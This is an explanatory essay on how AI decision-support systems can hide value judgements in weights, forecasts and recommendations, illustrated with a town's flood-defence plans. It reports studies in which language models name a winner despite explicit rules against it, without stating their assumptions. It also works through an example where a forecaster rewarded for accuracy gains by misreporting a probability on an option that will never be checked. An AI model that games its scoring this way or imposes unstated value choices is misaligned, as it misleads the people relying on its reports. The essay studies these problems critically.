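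One reply to Chang is that an imprecise weight produces the same pattern without a fourth relation. Suppose the council values a protected home at somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000, and a hectare of wetland at 200,000. The sea wall's 300 extra homes are then worth between 30m and 60m, and its extra costs come to 38m, including the wetland. The sea wall is therefore better at the top of the range, and the marsh is better at the bottom. Making the marsh 100,000 cheaper raises the sea wall's extra costs only to 38.1m, which is still within the range, so the council still can't choose between them.

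This reply explains the pattern, but not why the weight is imprecise. Better questions might bring out a more exact view from the council, or there may be no more exact view to find. Chang's argument from taste is fairly convincing for desserts but weaker for flood plans, since no councillor can judge how much a marsh matters to a town with the authority a diner has over their own tastes.

The two explanations call for different next steps. If the council is ignorant, it should visit the marsh, talk to people who have relocated, and ask again. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks the council can create a reason by committing itself to one of them, for example by deciding to be a town that keeps its marsh. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve such choices. A program could still produce an answer by using the midpoint of the range, 150,000 a home, and it would then choose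 the sea wall. But the council's values give no reason to use the midpoint rather than another figure, so this would be another case of silent value completion.

The system can at least look for these cases. When a user is torn between two plans, it can offer a small improvement to one of them and ask again. If the user is still torn, the system should record a range and leave the choice open.

### Weights from a language model

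A language model could spare the town most of this questioning. A councillor would describe the town's priorities in a paragraph, and the model would turn them into weights.

In one version of LISTEN, the system that Jovine and colleagues built to choose things like exam timetables, a model expresses trade-offs as weights. Ordinary software applies these weights to every option on scales from 0 to 1. The model then receives the winning option in its original units, criticises it and revises the weights. The main tests repeated this process for 25 rounds.

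Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN on flights, headphones and exam timetables, comparing its choices with one expert's ranking for each task. LISTEN generally matched or beat simple alternatives, such as giving every numerical criterion equal weight. The version that used a weighted sum did poorly when the expert had firm requirements, because high scores on other criteria could make up for failing a requirement. When the researchers removed requirements such as a minimum battery life from the headphones task, this version's choices improved significantly. A town with a spending limit should therefore enter it as a limit rather than rely on a large weight on cost.

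Jovine and colleagues also ran the system with the user's description deleted. Llama 3.3's choices usually got worse, as expected if it was using the description. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the difference was unclear in most of the tests. Its choices may have been based more on a general idea of a good flight than on what the traveller wanted. The researchers suggest that Gemini's small size may be part of the reason. Both models are now old.

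Boresta and colleagues had models stand in for the people. In their first experiment, three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played a clinic's intake worker, doctor and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first the ratings made sense. When projected overtime rose, all three rated overtime higher, and each role put more relative weight on its own concern than the others did.

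The three copies then exchanged and revised their scores for three rounds. Before this, all 12 measured differences between the roles had clearly pointed the expected way. Afterwards only 3 still did, and 6 had reversed. When the copies also exchanged arguments, only 1 still clearly pointed the expected way. Averaging the scores without discussion kept all 12 in the expected direction, though the arithmetic guarantees that. A town that wants to hear from tenants, shopkeepers and birdwatchers would lose much of the benefit of simulating them if discussion removed the differences between their views.

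The ratings have the same problem as any weight without a range. Suppose a model rates overtime 8 and waiting 4 without comparing minutes of one with minutes of the other. Boresta and colleagues chose scales of 60 minutes for overtime and 120 for waiting, so one minute of overtime would count as much as four minutes of waiting. If both scales had been 60 minutes, it would count as much as two.

The second experiment asked larger Qwen models to choose between two emergency department arrangements rather than rate them, and showed each pair in both orders. Someone with a definite preference would pick the first option exactly half the time. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, picked it 69 to 82% of the time, depending on the role it played. Always guessing the first option correctly predicted the 9-billion-parameter model's choices 86 to 90% of the time, and adding the waiting times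 and opening hours didn't make the predictions more accurate. In 6 of 30 test choices, that model picked an arrangement that was worse on both measures, and each time that arrangement was shown first.

Asking a question again with the order reversed reveals this fault immediately, but repeating it in the same order does not. When Boresta and colleagues repeated questions in the same order, the models gave the same answer 75 to 90% of the time, about as consistently as the people in the kidney studies. Stronger models may be less sensitive to order, but the check is easy enough to run on any model.

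A model's weights can still be useful as a first draft if the town can see them as prices and change them. "This assumes that protecting one more home is worth 214,000" gives a councillor a specific figure to dispute. The town should also run the system once with its description deleted. If the system still ranks the same plan first, the description may have had little effect on the choice.

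## Getting forecasts that do not hide value judgements

Even if councillors set every weight themselves, the result can contain someone else's value judgement, because the weights are multiplied by forecasts that may contain one. If the system reports that the sea wall would protect 900 homes, the council will probably treat that number as a fact. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether experts can supply facts without making value judgements, and most of their arguments also apply to forecasting systems.

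### How strong the evidence has to be

Some familiar arguments hold that science involves values because people choose which problems to study, or because scientists have biases like everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought these arguments were weak, since an opponent could reply that such judgements are no part of the scientific method. His own argument concerns the method itself:

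1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner compares two hypotheses: that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want far more confidence before accepting the first, because a mistake could kill someone.

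A little algebra gives the level of confidence someone needs. Let p be the probability that the town floods tonight, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured against what the right choice would have cost. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Warning people is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

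p > F / (F + M)

If one council thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If another thinks a miss is only 4 times as bad, its threshold is 20%. When the probability is 10%, the first council should issue a warning and the second should not, even if they agree about the weather.

Suppose the system reports only "no flood expected". To turn a 10% chance of a flood into that report, somebody had to set a threshold above 10%, which implies that a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A program that announces whichever outcome is more likely uses a threshold of 50%, which implies that the two errors are equally bad. Hardly anyone living near the harbour would agree with that, but they can't object because the report doesn't tell them a judgement was made.

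### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch can't serve both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist always used the strictest standard, the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist gives them both the probability instead, each can weigh the consequences of their own decision.

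Jeffrey does the same with a frozen lake. Suppose the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and someone would enjoy skating exactly as much as they would hate getting wet. The expected values of skating and a soaking are then in the ratio 4 × 1 to 1 × 1, so they should skate. Someone who minds a soaking five times as much can use the same estimate of the ice, but for them the comparison is 4 against 5, so they should stay on the bank.

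A pure predictor does what Jeffrey asks of a scientist. It reports a 10% chance of a flood and leaves its readers to decide what to do. A hospital on the quay might move its patients at a 1% chance, while the owner of a beach kiosk might not pack up until the chance reached 30%. For people who find probabilities hard to use, the system could turn the number into conditional advice that still leaves the value judgement to them: "Issue a warning if you think a miss would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm."

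Jeffrey saw several difficulties with this view. One was that it looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. This difficulty matters less for forecasting software, which can easily print a probability with every answer.

### Whether a probability is also something to accept

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports that the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal.

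The expert may need a probability for the 10%, then a probability for that probability, but in practice this series stops quickly. Suppose the town's engineers have two flood models. They give a 90% chance to the model that forecasts an 8% chance of a flood, and a 10% chance to the model that forecasts 30%. The combined probability is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30%, or 10.2%. This figure includes their doubt about the models without requiring them to accept either one. They could question the 90% too, but they will soon run out of evidence for another probability. They can then use the last figure without declaring it true.

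The engineers still have to decide when to stop testing and publish, and how long they should test depends partly on how much harm an error would do. That decision is a value judgement, but a much smaller one than deciding for everyone whether a 10% chance is worth a warning.

In *Inductive risk* (2022), Dressel considers an ideal scientist who handles probabilities perfectly. Dressel concludes that Rudner's argument fails to show that such a scientist must make value judgements, at least in any way that undermines the ideal of value-free science, but does better at showing that the scientist sometimes should. The first conclusion supports Jeffrey's view that an expert can in principle separate the forecast from the decision. Dressel also warns that when experts don't separate them, their values may rule out options that other people would have wanted to consider, without those people's consent.

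### Choices made before the forecast

A more practical objection is that people make value judgements before a system calculates any probability. For example, someone has to decide what counts as a flood. Suppose the town has records for 100 years. In 10 of those years water entered people's homes, and in another 10 the clerk wrote only "water in the street". The yearly chance of a flood is 10% if street water doesn't count and 20% if it does. Someone whose threshold for buying flood barriers is 5% would buy them either way, but someone whose threshold is 15% would buy them only if street water counts.

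The system can report both figures or ask the town for its definition. It can't do that for every choice, because a large model depends on thousands of them. It should focus on the choices that could move the forecast past a threshold somebody cares about.

Often nobody now involved in making a forecast chose the values in it. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) gives the example of a hospital technician who follows standard procedures without knowing which errors they were meant to avoid. The values in the results belong to an institution, or to people who set the standard long ago. Magnus uses Per Wikman-Svahn's term for this, "value inertia". Software can be worse, because an engineer may take shortcuts to meet a deadline, and the resulting risks needn't reflect anybody's values. A company that sells flood forecasts could honestly say that it added no values of its own, even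 though its model uses a definition of flood damage that an insurer wrote decades ago.

Magnus also separates how bad it would be to be wrong about something from how bad the thing itself would be. An engineer can reasonably demand more evidence before calling the quay safe, because a mistake could drown people. But the engineer has no reason to think the quay is safe just because a flood would ruin the town.

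A system that reports probabilities should not adjust them out of caution, even when the caution is reasonable. Suppose engineers think the chance of a flood is 4% but report 8% to be safe. A council that issues warnings at 5% or above will then issue one that its own values don't justify. The council's threshold already allows for caution, and the engineers have added more without telling anyone.

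### What machine learning adds

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a machine-learning model's test score at best measures its performance on a particular problem and dataset. Developers choose what the model predicts, which data to use and how to measure errors, and all three choices can involve value judgements.

The town wants to know which homes will flood, but insurance claims may be the easiest data to get. A model trained on claims will forecast claims, so tenants without insurance will hardly appear in the results. It could still score very well, because the test data would leave out the same people. Ratti (2026) argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that using machine learning can commit scientists to subtle choices of method that profoundly affect what they find out. In one of Ratti's examples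 of losing control, a network classifies medical images as cancer or not by using non-medical information left in the image.

The measure of error can change a forecast even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a storm floods no homes and a 20% chance that it floods 500. If the system has to give a single number, the best number depends on how developers penalise errors:

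| Penalty | Forecast with the lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|
| The size of the error | 0 homes |
| The square of the error | 100 homes |
| The size of the error, with underestimates counting 19 times as much | 500 homes |

The last row contains the same judgement as the first council's flood warning, that missing a flood is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Here the judgement is built into the training process, where councillors are unlikely to look. The system can avoid this by reporting the two outcomes and their probabilities instead of a single number.

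Averages can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose a model's forecasts of water depth are wrong by an average of 5 cm for 950 homes inland and 40 cm for 50 homes on the quay. Its overall average error is 6.75 cm. A second model that is wrong by 7 cm everywhere has a worse average, so a developer who looks only at that figure would choose the first. The people on the quay, who need the forecast most, would prefer the second. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists lower accuracy for minority groups as a risk of predictive models when nobody takes steps to prevent it.

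Even a fair score may not carry over to the future. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the usual inference from a test score to future performance assumes that the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. A model that did well on 40 years of tides may do badly once the sea has risen.

The wording of a forecast can also involve a value judgement. The philosopher Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientific advisers have to make value judgements partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Suppose the town's system has to describe risks below 10% as "low" and higher ones as "moderate", and its estimate is somewhere between 8% and 12%. People may stay when they should leave if it chooses "low", and some will leave unnecessarily if it chooses "moderate", so the safer word depends on which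 mistake is worse. This problem will come up often because language models normally answer in words, but printing the numerical estimate beside the word mostly fixes it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this "performative prediction". For this reason, the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

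Publishing these forecasts can affect whether they come true. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, describes how a published probability might lead donors and journalists to act in ways that help the favourite. It could also hurt the favourite if supporters assume the election is won and stay at home. According to the paper, researchers don't yet have good ways to separate the effect of market prices from that of everything else people read, so the size of these effects is less clear than how they might work.

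Sometimes no single forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about Covid-19, adapted here to floods. Suppose the council will evacuate the harbour if the forecast chance of people getting trapped is above 50%. If it evacuates, nobody gets trapped, and if it doesn't, somebody certainly will. Any forecast above 50% leads to an evacuation, so the true chance is zero. Any other forecast leads the council to do nothing, so the true chance is 100%.

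A forecaster could get around this by choosing at random between 49% and 51%. The council would evacuate half the time, people would get trapped the other half, and the forecasts would be about right on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however the predictions affect events. But it also shows that such predictions can explain none of the variation in what happens, and in the harbour example they would lead the council to evacuate people at random.

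In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if published. Suppose families in the flood-prone district will mostly do what their neighbours do. If the system publishes a forecast that 90% will accept relocation, people may expect the district to empty, and 90% accept. If it publishes a forecast of 10%, most people expect their neighbours to stay, and 10% accept. Accuracy gives no reason to choose between these forecasts, but publishing only one would influence whether the district survives. The system should report both possibilities and explain what would lead to each.

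### Accurate forecasts that do harm

An accurate forecast can also lead people to make a bad decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong people.

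This might go unnoticed, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. For fast-growing tumours, the figure is 50% with treatment and 30% without. When the hospital treated everyone, the two groups' survival rates were 80% and 50%. Under the new policy, they are 80% and 30%. The model now appears to separate the groups better because the hospital has stopped treating patients it could have helped.

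van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model is useless for decisions if its probabilities match the results both before and after doctors start using it. If the same share of patients die as the model predicted from the old data, then using the model hasn't changed how many die. A council should be equally unimpressed by a forecast of 200 flooded homes that comes true after the council has spent a year trying to prevent it.

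Retraining a model on outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced can make things worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a scarce form of life support to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. Patients who have had stem-cell transplants might fall below that line and do worse because they don't get the treatment. If the treatment later improved enough to help them, doctors would have no results showing this. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this leaves the system with less data to learn from.

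Acting on a prediction can prevent people from learning whether it was right, even if the outcome doesn't change. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors might withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. They can't learn from the death whether their prediction was right. Similarly, if the town stops repairing a street's drains because of a forecast that everyone will leave, it won't learn whether people would have stayed.

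### A forecast for each choice

The hospital needed two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without. The council likewise needs to know what would happen if it evacuated the harbour and if it didn't. Boeken and colleagues explain that these conditional forecasts can be correct even when no single forecast can. In the evacuation example, the chance of people getting trapped is zero if the council evacuates and 100% if it doesn't, whatever the council decides after reading the forecasts.

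That works only if the council's choice is the only way the forecast affects the outcome. If some residents read "100%" and leave on their own, the forecast is wrong again. The system would then need to include the residents' response among the conditions, or forecast what would happen after everyone had read the report.

The forecast must also be about what a choice would cause, which past data may not show. Suppose the town evacuated in ten severe storms, with an average of 30 injuries, and did nothing in ten mild ones, with an average of 5. A system that only matched choices with results would forecast that evacuating increases injuries. The council needs an estimate of how many people would have been hurt in the severe storms without an evacuation.

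Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy creates another problem, because the town can check the forecast only for the option it picks. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, adapted here to the marsh and the sea wall, the marsh has a 50% chance of lasting a century and the wall has a 25% chance. The town will build whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared error. If the forecaster is honest, the town builds the marsh and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the marsh a 20% chance, the town builds the wall and never learns that the marsh forecast was false. The expected penalty is then only about 0.19, because the wall's fate is easier to predict.

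One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the town. That gives the forecaster a reason to steer the town towards the better option, but someone has to define "well" in a form the scoring system can use. This brings back the problem that designers avoided by leaving value judgements to people. Scientist AI instead trains its predictor on a fixed set of data, so that the predictor gains nothing from what people choose. For a decision as slow as building a sea wall, the town could also ask a second forecaster to examine the rejected options.

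### What to demand from a forecast

Before using a forecast, the town should ask for:

1. **Probabilities as well as verdicts.** If the system reports "no flood expected", ask what threshold it used and how much worse than a false alarm that makes a miss.
2. **Definitions.** Find out what counts as a flood or a protected home, over what period and in what size of storm.
3. **Results under other reasonable assumptions.** These matter most when another definition or model would move the forecast past the town's threshold.
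4. **The source of the data.** Check whether it recorded the thing the town cares about or something easier to count, and who is missing from it.
5. **The penalty for errors.** Ask which errors counted most in training, and whether anyone raised or lowered the figures to be cautious.
6. **Errors for each group.** A good average for the whole town is little comfort to people on the quay.
7. **A number beside every word such as "low" or "likely".** Ask for a range as well if the number is uncertain.
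8. **A separate forecast for each option, including doing nothing.** Each should estimate what that option would cause and allow for people's reactions to the forecast.
9. **A record of earlier forecasts and what people did after reading them.** Without the second part, nobody can tell whether a forecast failed or a warning worked.
10. **A list of questions the system declined to answer.** A safety filter like the Scientist AI guardrail may have withheld a forecast that the town needs.

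## Showing options without choosing for the user

Once the town has its criteria and forecasts, the system still has to present the plans to the council. The most neutral way is to show every undominated option. For the town, that means at most four plans, which a council can read in a table in a minute.

### Why the list gets too long

Suppose a planner generates 100 layouts at random and scores them on criteria that have nothing to do with each other. The number of undominated layouts depends heavily on the number of criteria:

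| Criteria | Undominated layouts out of 100, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |

These averages follow from a formula in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026). A layout stays on the list if none of the other 99 beats it on every criterion. If there are two criteria and a layout is exactly in the middle on both, another random layout has a 1 in 4 chance of beating it on both, so one of the 99 almost certainly will. With five criteria, the chance is 1 in 32, and a layout in the middle on all five stays on the list about 4% of the time. With ten, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and such a layout stays on the list 91% of the time.

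Ilienko and Jin also work out that dominance stops removing options when the number of criteria reaches about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is 13.3 criteria for 100 options. With 14 criteria, dominance would remove fewer than one of the 100 layouts on average.

Searching through more candidates makes the list longer. With five criteria, 5,000 random layouts would leave about 320 undominated ones. That is a smaller share than 44 in 100, but far more for the user to read.

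Real criteria are rarely independent. Layouts that protect more homes tend to cost more, and conflicts like this lengthen the list of undominated layouts. Criteria that rise and fall together, such as homes kept dry and roads kept open, shorten it. In both cases, dominance removes fewer layouts as the town adds more of the criteria it cares about.

Many of the remaining layouts will be nearly identical. If one costs 10,000 less than another but protects one fewer home, both stay on the list, although hardly anyone would want to study both. The system can group layouts that differ by less than a set amount, but somebody has to choose that amount. If the town chooses 1m and five homes, it has made a small value judgement that anyone can see and change.

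### Sliders in radiotherapy

Doctors who treat cancer with radiation face the same problem and have more experience with it than most people. A treatment plan has to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it, and past some point, sparing one organ further means giving more radiation to another or less to the tumour. In the older method, a planner sets weights for these goals, runs an optimiser, looks at the result and tries again. The doctor often first sees the dose when the plan is finished, after the planner has settled many of the trade-offs.

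Multicriteria software calculates a set of undominated plans in advance, then gives the user one slider for each objective. When the user moves a slider to improve one objective, the screen immediately shows the effect on the others, because the software blends the plans it has already calculated. The user doesn't have to read through a list of plans. In one trial, the software calculated about four plans per objective. At that rate, 15 objectives would need only about 60 plans.

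In 2012, David Craft and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital compared the two methods on ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer. Planning took an average of 12 minutes with the new software and 135 with the old. The doctors' own time rose from about 5 minutes to 9. When the treating doctors compared the plans without knowing which was which, they preferred the multicriteria plan every time.

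Later studies mostly agree that multicriteria planning saves time. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, reports a median of 37 minutes of active planning, compared with 91, though the dose inside the target was slightly less even. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two doctors rated all nine multicriteria plans above the plans the clinic had approved, again without knowing which was which. But the approved plans were made with a different company's software, so the sliders may not explain all of the improvement.

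These studies compare two ways of making a plan, but they don't show whether doctors should move the sliders themselves. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing that in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*. They asked doctors to choose new plans for 22 patients they had treated, without seeing the plans that planning staff had already made with multicriteria software. Prostate cases had nine sliders on average and brain tumours had 15.

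Two weeks later, the doctors compared the two plans for each patient blind:

| | Preferred the plan a doctor chose | Preferred the planning staff's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, treating doctor | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, treating doctor | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, a doctor who had not planned | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The samples are too small to show that the staff's plans were better, and the doctors considered every plan acceptable. Still, people who had just set their own trade-offs did not reliably recognise the resulting plan as the one they wanted. In one brain case, the doctor wanted something halfway between the two plans. This fits the kidney studies, in which people often chose differently on different days when the options were close.

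The doctors did learn from the sliders. One said "that was a good deal" after trading one dose for another, and Müller and colleagues report that the doctors understood the cases better after seeing what they had to give up for each gain. Their time on prostate cases also fell from 13 minutes to 7. But *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* warns that the choices vary with the doctor's experience and are demanding for those with little practice.

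*Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that calculates the undominated plans and then picks the one that gives equal emphasis to all objectives, instead of giving users sliders to choose with. Four planning staff each scored ten of its plans, and 33 of the 40 scores (82.5%) counted as acceptable. Only 10 of those meant "use as is". The other 23 meant that the plan needed changes to suit the doctor's preferences.

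Equal emphasis isn't neutral because, as with the town's wetland, an organ that the list splits into two objectives counts for more. The tool's makers at least declare the rule, and staff can adjust the plan before a doctor approves it. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* tests an approach in between. Each of two hospitals used sliders on ten past patients to set its preferences, and the software then applied them automatically to 20 others. This saves a lot of work, but it gives a patient with unusual priorities the hospital's usual trade-off.

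Sliders would suit the town's flood layouts, but layouts are harder to blend than radiation plans. A mixture of two dose patterns is usually close to a plan that a machine can deliver, although Huang and colleagues note that quality often drops when the software turns the blend into a deliverable plan. Half a sea wall combined with half a relocation may not be a workable plan, so the town's software would have to move to the nearest real layout and show that layout's figures.

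### When stated values settle the choice

A system can also shorten the list by using only what the town has said about its values. Suppose the council won't commit to exact weights but agrees that protecting 1,000 homes instead of 550 matters at least as much as cutting the cost from 120m to 50m, and that this cut matters at least as much as saving 40 hectares of wetland. Many sets of weights fit both statements.

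*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from robust ordinal regression, a branch of decision analysis, to check whether a user's stated values settle a choice between two plans. The test subtracts the second plan's weighted score from the first's and finds the lowest and highest values this difference can have under any weights that fit the user's statements. If the lowest is above zero, the first plan wins whatever the exact weights, and if the highest is below zero, the second plan wins. Otherwise, the stated values don't determine a winner, and the system shouldn't choose one.

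A computer can do this quickly, and here it takes only a few sums. In the additive model, the score difference is largest and smallest at corners of the region of permitted weights. The council's two statements leave three corners: all the weight on homes, half each on homes and cost, and a third on each criterion. At those corners, the sea wall's score minus the marsh's is 0.67, 0.12 and −0.25. The sign changes, so the council's statements don't settle which option scores higher.

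| Comparison | Using the two statements | Adding "wetland gets at most 0.05" |
|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall, minus B, marsh | −0.25 to 0.67 | 0.06 to 0.67 |
| A, sea wall, minus C, relocation | −0.22 to 0.17 | −0.22 to 0.17 |
| B, marsh, minus C, relocation | −0.89 to 0.06 | −0.89 to 0.06 |

The two statements are not enough to rank any of the three plans above another. But the sea wall ranks above the small wall (D) under all permitted weights, even though the small wall is cheaper and destroys less wetland. The test can therefore rank some pairs of options that dominance cannot.

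If the council adds that the wetland's weight is at most 0.05, the sea wall scores at least 0.06 higher than the marsh. The system can then drop the marsh and report which statement ruled it out, leaving the sea wall and relocation. Relocation costs 40m more and protects 100 more homes, so if the wetland had no value, the choice would depend on whether protecting a home is worth more than 400,000. Any value the council puts on the wetland lowers that figure. The system can report this threshold and leave the choice to the council.

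Adding a statement that is consistent with the earlier ones can settle more pairs but can never reverse an earlier verdict. The council can therefore start with the statements everyone accepts and add the disputed ones last. The test assumes that the additive model fits, and it needs every weight to be above zero. If a criterion's weight could be zero, a plan that is better on that criterion and equal on the others would only tie.

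A person may also reject a verdict that follows from the stated values. Pan and colleagues checked this with people who had compared AI conversations on four criteria and then overall. Dominance alone settled 78% of about 30,000 comparisons, and its verdict contradicted the person's own in 0.9% of the cases where the person had named a winner. Assuming that every criterion deserved a weight between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 756 comparisons, but the contradiction rate for those, measured the same way, was 3.9%.

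Verdicts were worse when the software inferred the limits from a few answers. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues used up to four of each rater's earlier choices to narrow the range of possible weights for that rater. This settled 110 more comparisons, but of the 106 that could be checked, 16 went against the rater. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted their answers. A system that removes a plan on such evidence should therefore keep it available and show which answers led to its removal.

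Whose scores go into the test matters even more. When Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness with the average of three other people's, the error rate on the same 2,707 comparisons rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Figures for homes and hectares are safer to use, because councillors can check them. If the town adds "how pleasant the waterfront would be" as a criterion, the system needs each councillor's own score for it.

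### How often models name a winner anyway

The term "silent value completion" also comes from Pan and colleagues, who built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to measure it. The benchmark tests language models as judges of other models' answers, which requires the same kind of choice as advising a council. Each item is a pair of answers to a simple problem, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Five yes-or-no criteria cover things like correctness, supporting facts and length. In one pair, both answers are correct, but only one includes all the required facts and only the other keeps to the word limit.

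In the main test, the models received a list showing which of two answers was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers themselves. They also received a rule for using the list. If one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, it won. If the two were the same on every criterion, they were equal. If each was better on at least one criterion, the model had to say that the comparison was undetermined. The instructions explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes.

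Six open-weight models took this test without first writing out their reasoning. Each got all 2,855 easy pairs right. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner anyway between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. Many choices changed, and GLM-4-9B picked the answer in the same position both times in 766 of the conflicts. Across all six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap. All of them went to the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned this kind of majority vote.

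Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of the five criteria and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. They also got all the easy pairs right, so they weren't just declining to answer.

Reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but most users don't supply one. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions didn't specify the trade-offs, it named one in 176 of 400 cases, although its own report of the criteria showed the conflict every time. In 119 of those cases (30% of the 400), it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two conditions also used different answer formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

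The model stated its assumptions more often when it compared real chatbot answers and could explain itself. It named a winner despite a conflict in 36 cases, and stated its assumption in 29 of them.

Following the rule perfectly doesn't help if the model misjudges the criteria. Pan and colleagues picked out 23 pairs in which four human raters all saw the same conflict. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, because its scores showed no conflict. So whenever the town can, it should give the system a finished table of forecasts instead of asking the system to score plans from a description.

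### The prices inside a recommendation

Any system that does choose must put some price on what the user gives up. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured those prices directly. They told six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse offers such as €10 for waiting another 30 minutes for an appointment. By varying the sum and repeating each question five times, they found the payment at which a model accepted half the time:

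| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Food 60 minutes late | Electric shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

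All six models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The differences still show how much a user can delegate without knowing it. Someone who values an hour of their time at €10 would lose €9 whenever an assistant accepted €1 for it. The request doesn't include the value of this person's time, so the model has to supply a figure, and the user sees only the answer "Yes".

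People's prices differ too, and there is no correct price for a stranger, but a price that changes for no good reason is harder to defend. When Cedro and colleagues rewrote the waiting question in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama's price was €0.96 in English and €6.14 in French, and in Chinese it refused even €1,000. Local living costs don't explain that pattern. In one case, adding a single space changed Gemini's answer from accepting to refusing.

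Each model also turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, for example by refusing €1,000 that required no waiting. When asked why, models often called the offer suspicious. People sometimes react the same way, and the suspicion may be sensible with a real offer, but a planning system that distrusts any option without a drawback could reject the best plan. Asking the models to reason first mostly removed this fault. It also changed their prices, with Mixtral's falling from €7.95 to €0.55.

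### An audit for buyers

A town that is thinking of buying a planning system can combine the two methods and test it before signing. It needs some invented plans and a spreadsheet:

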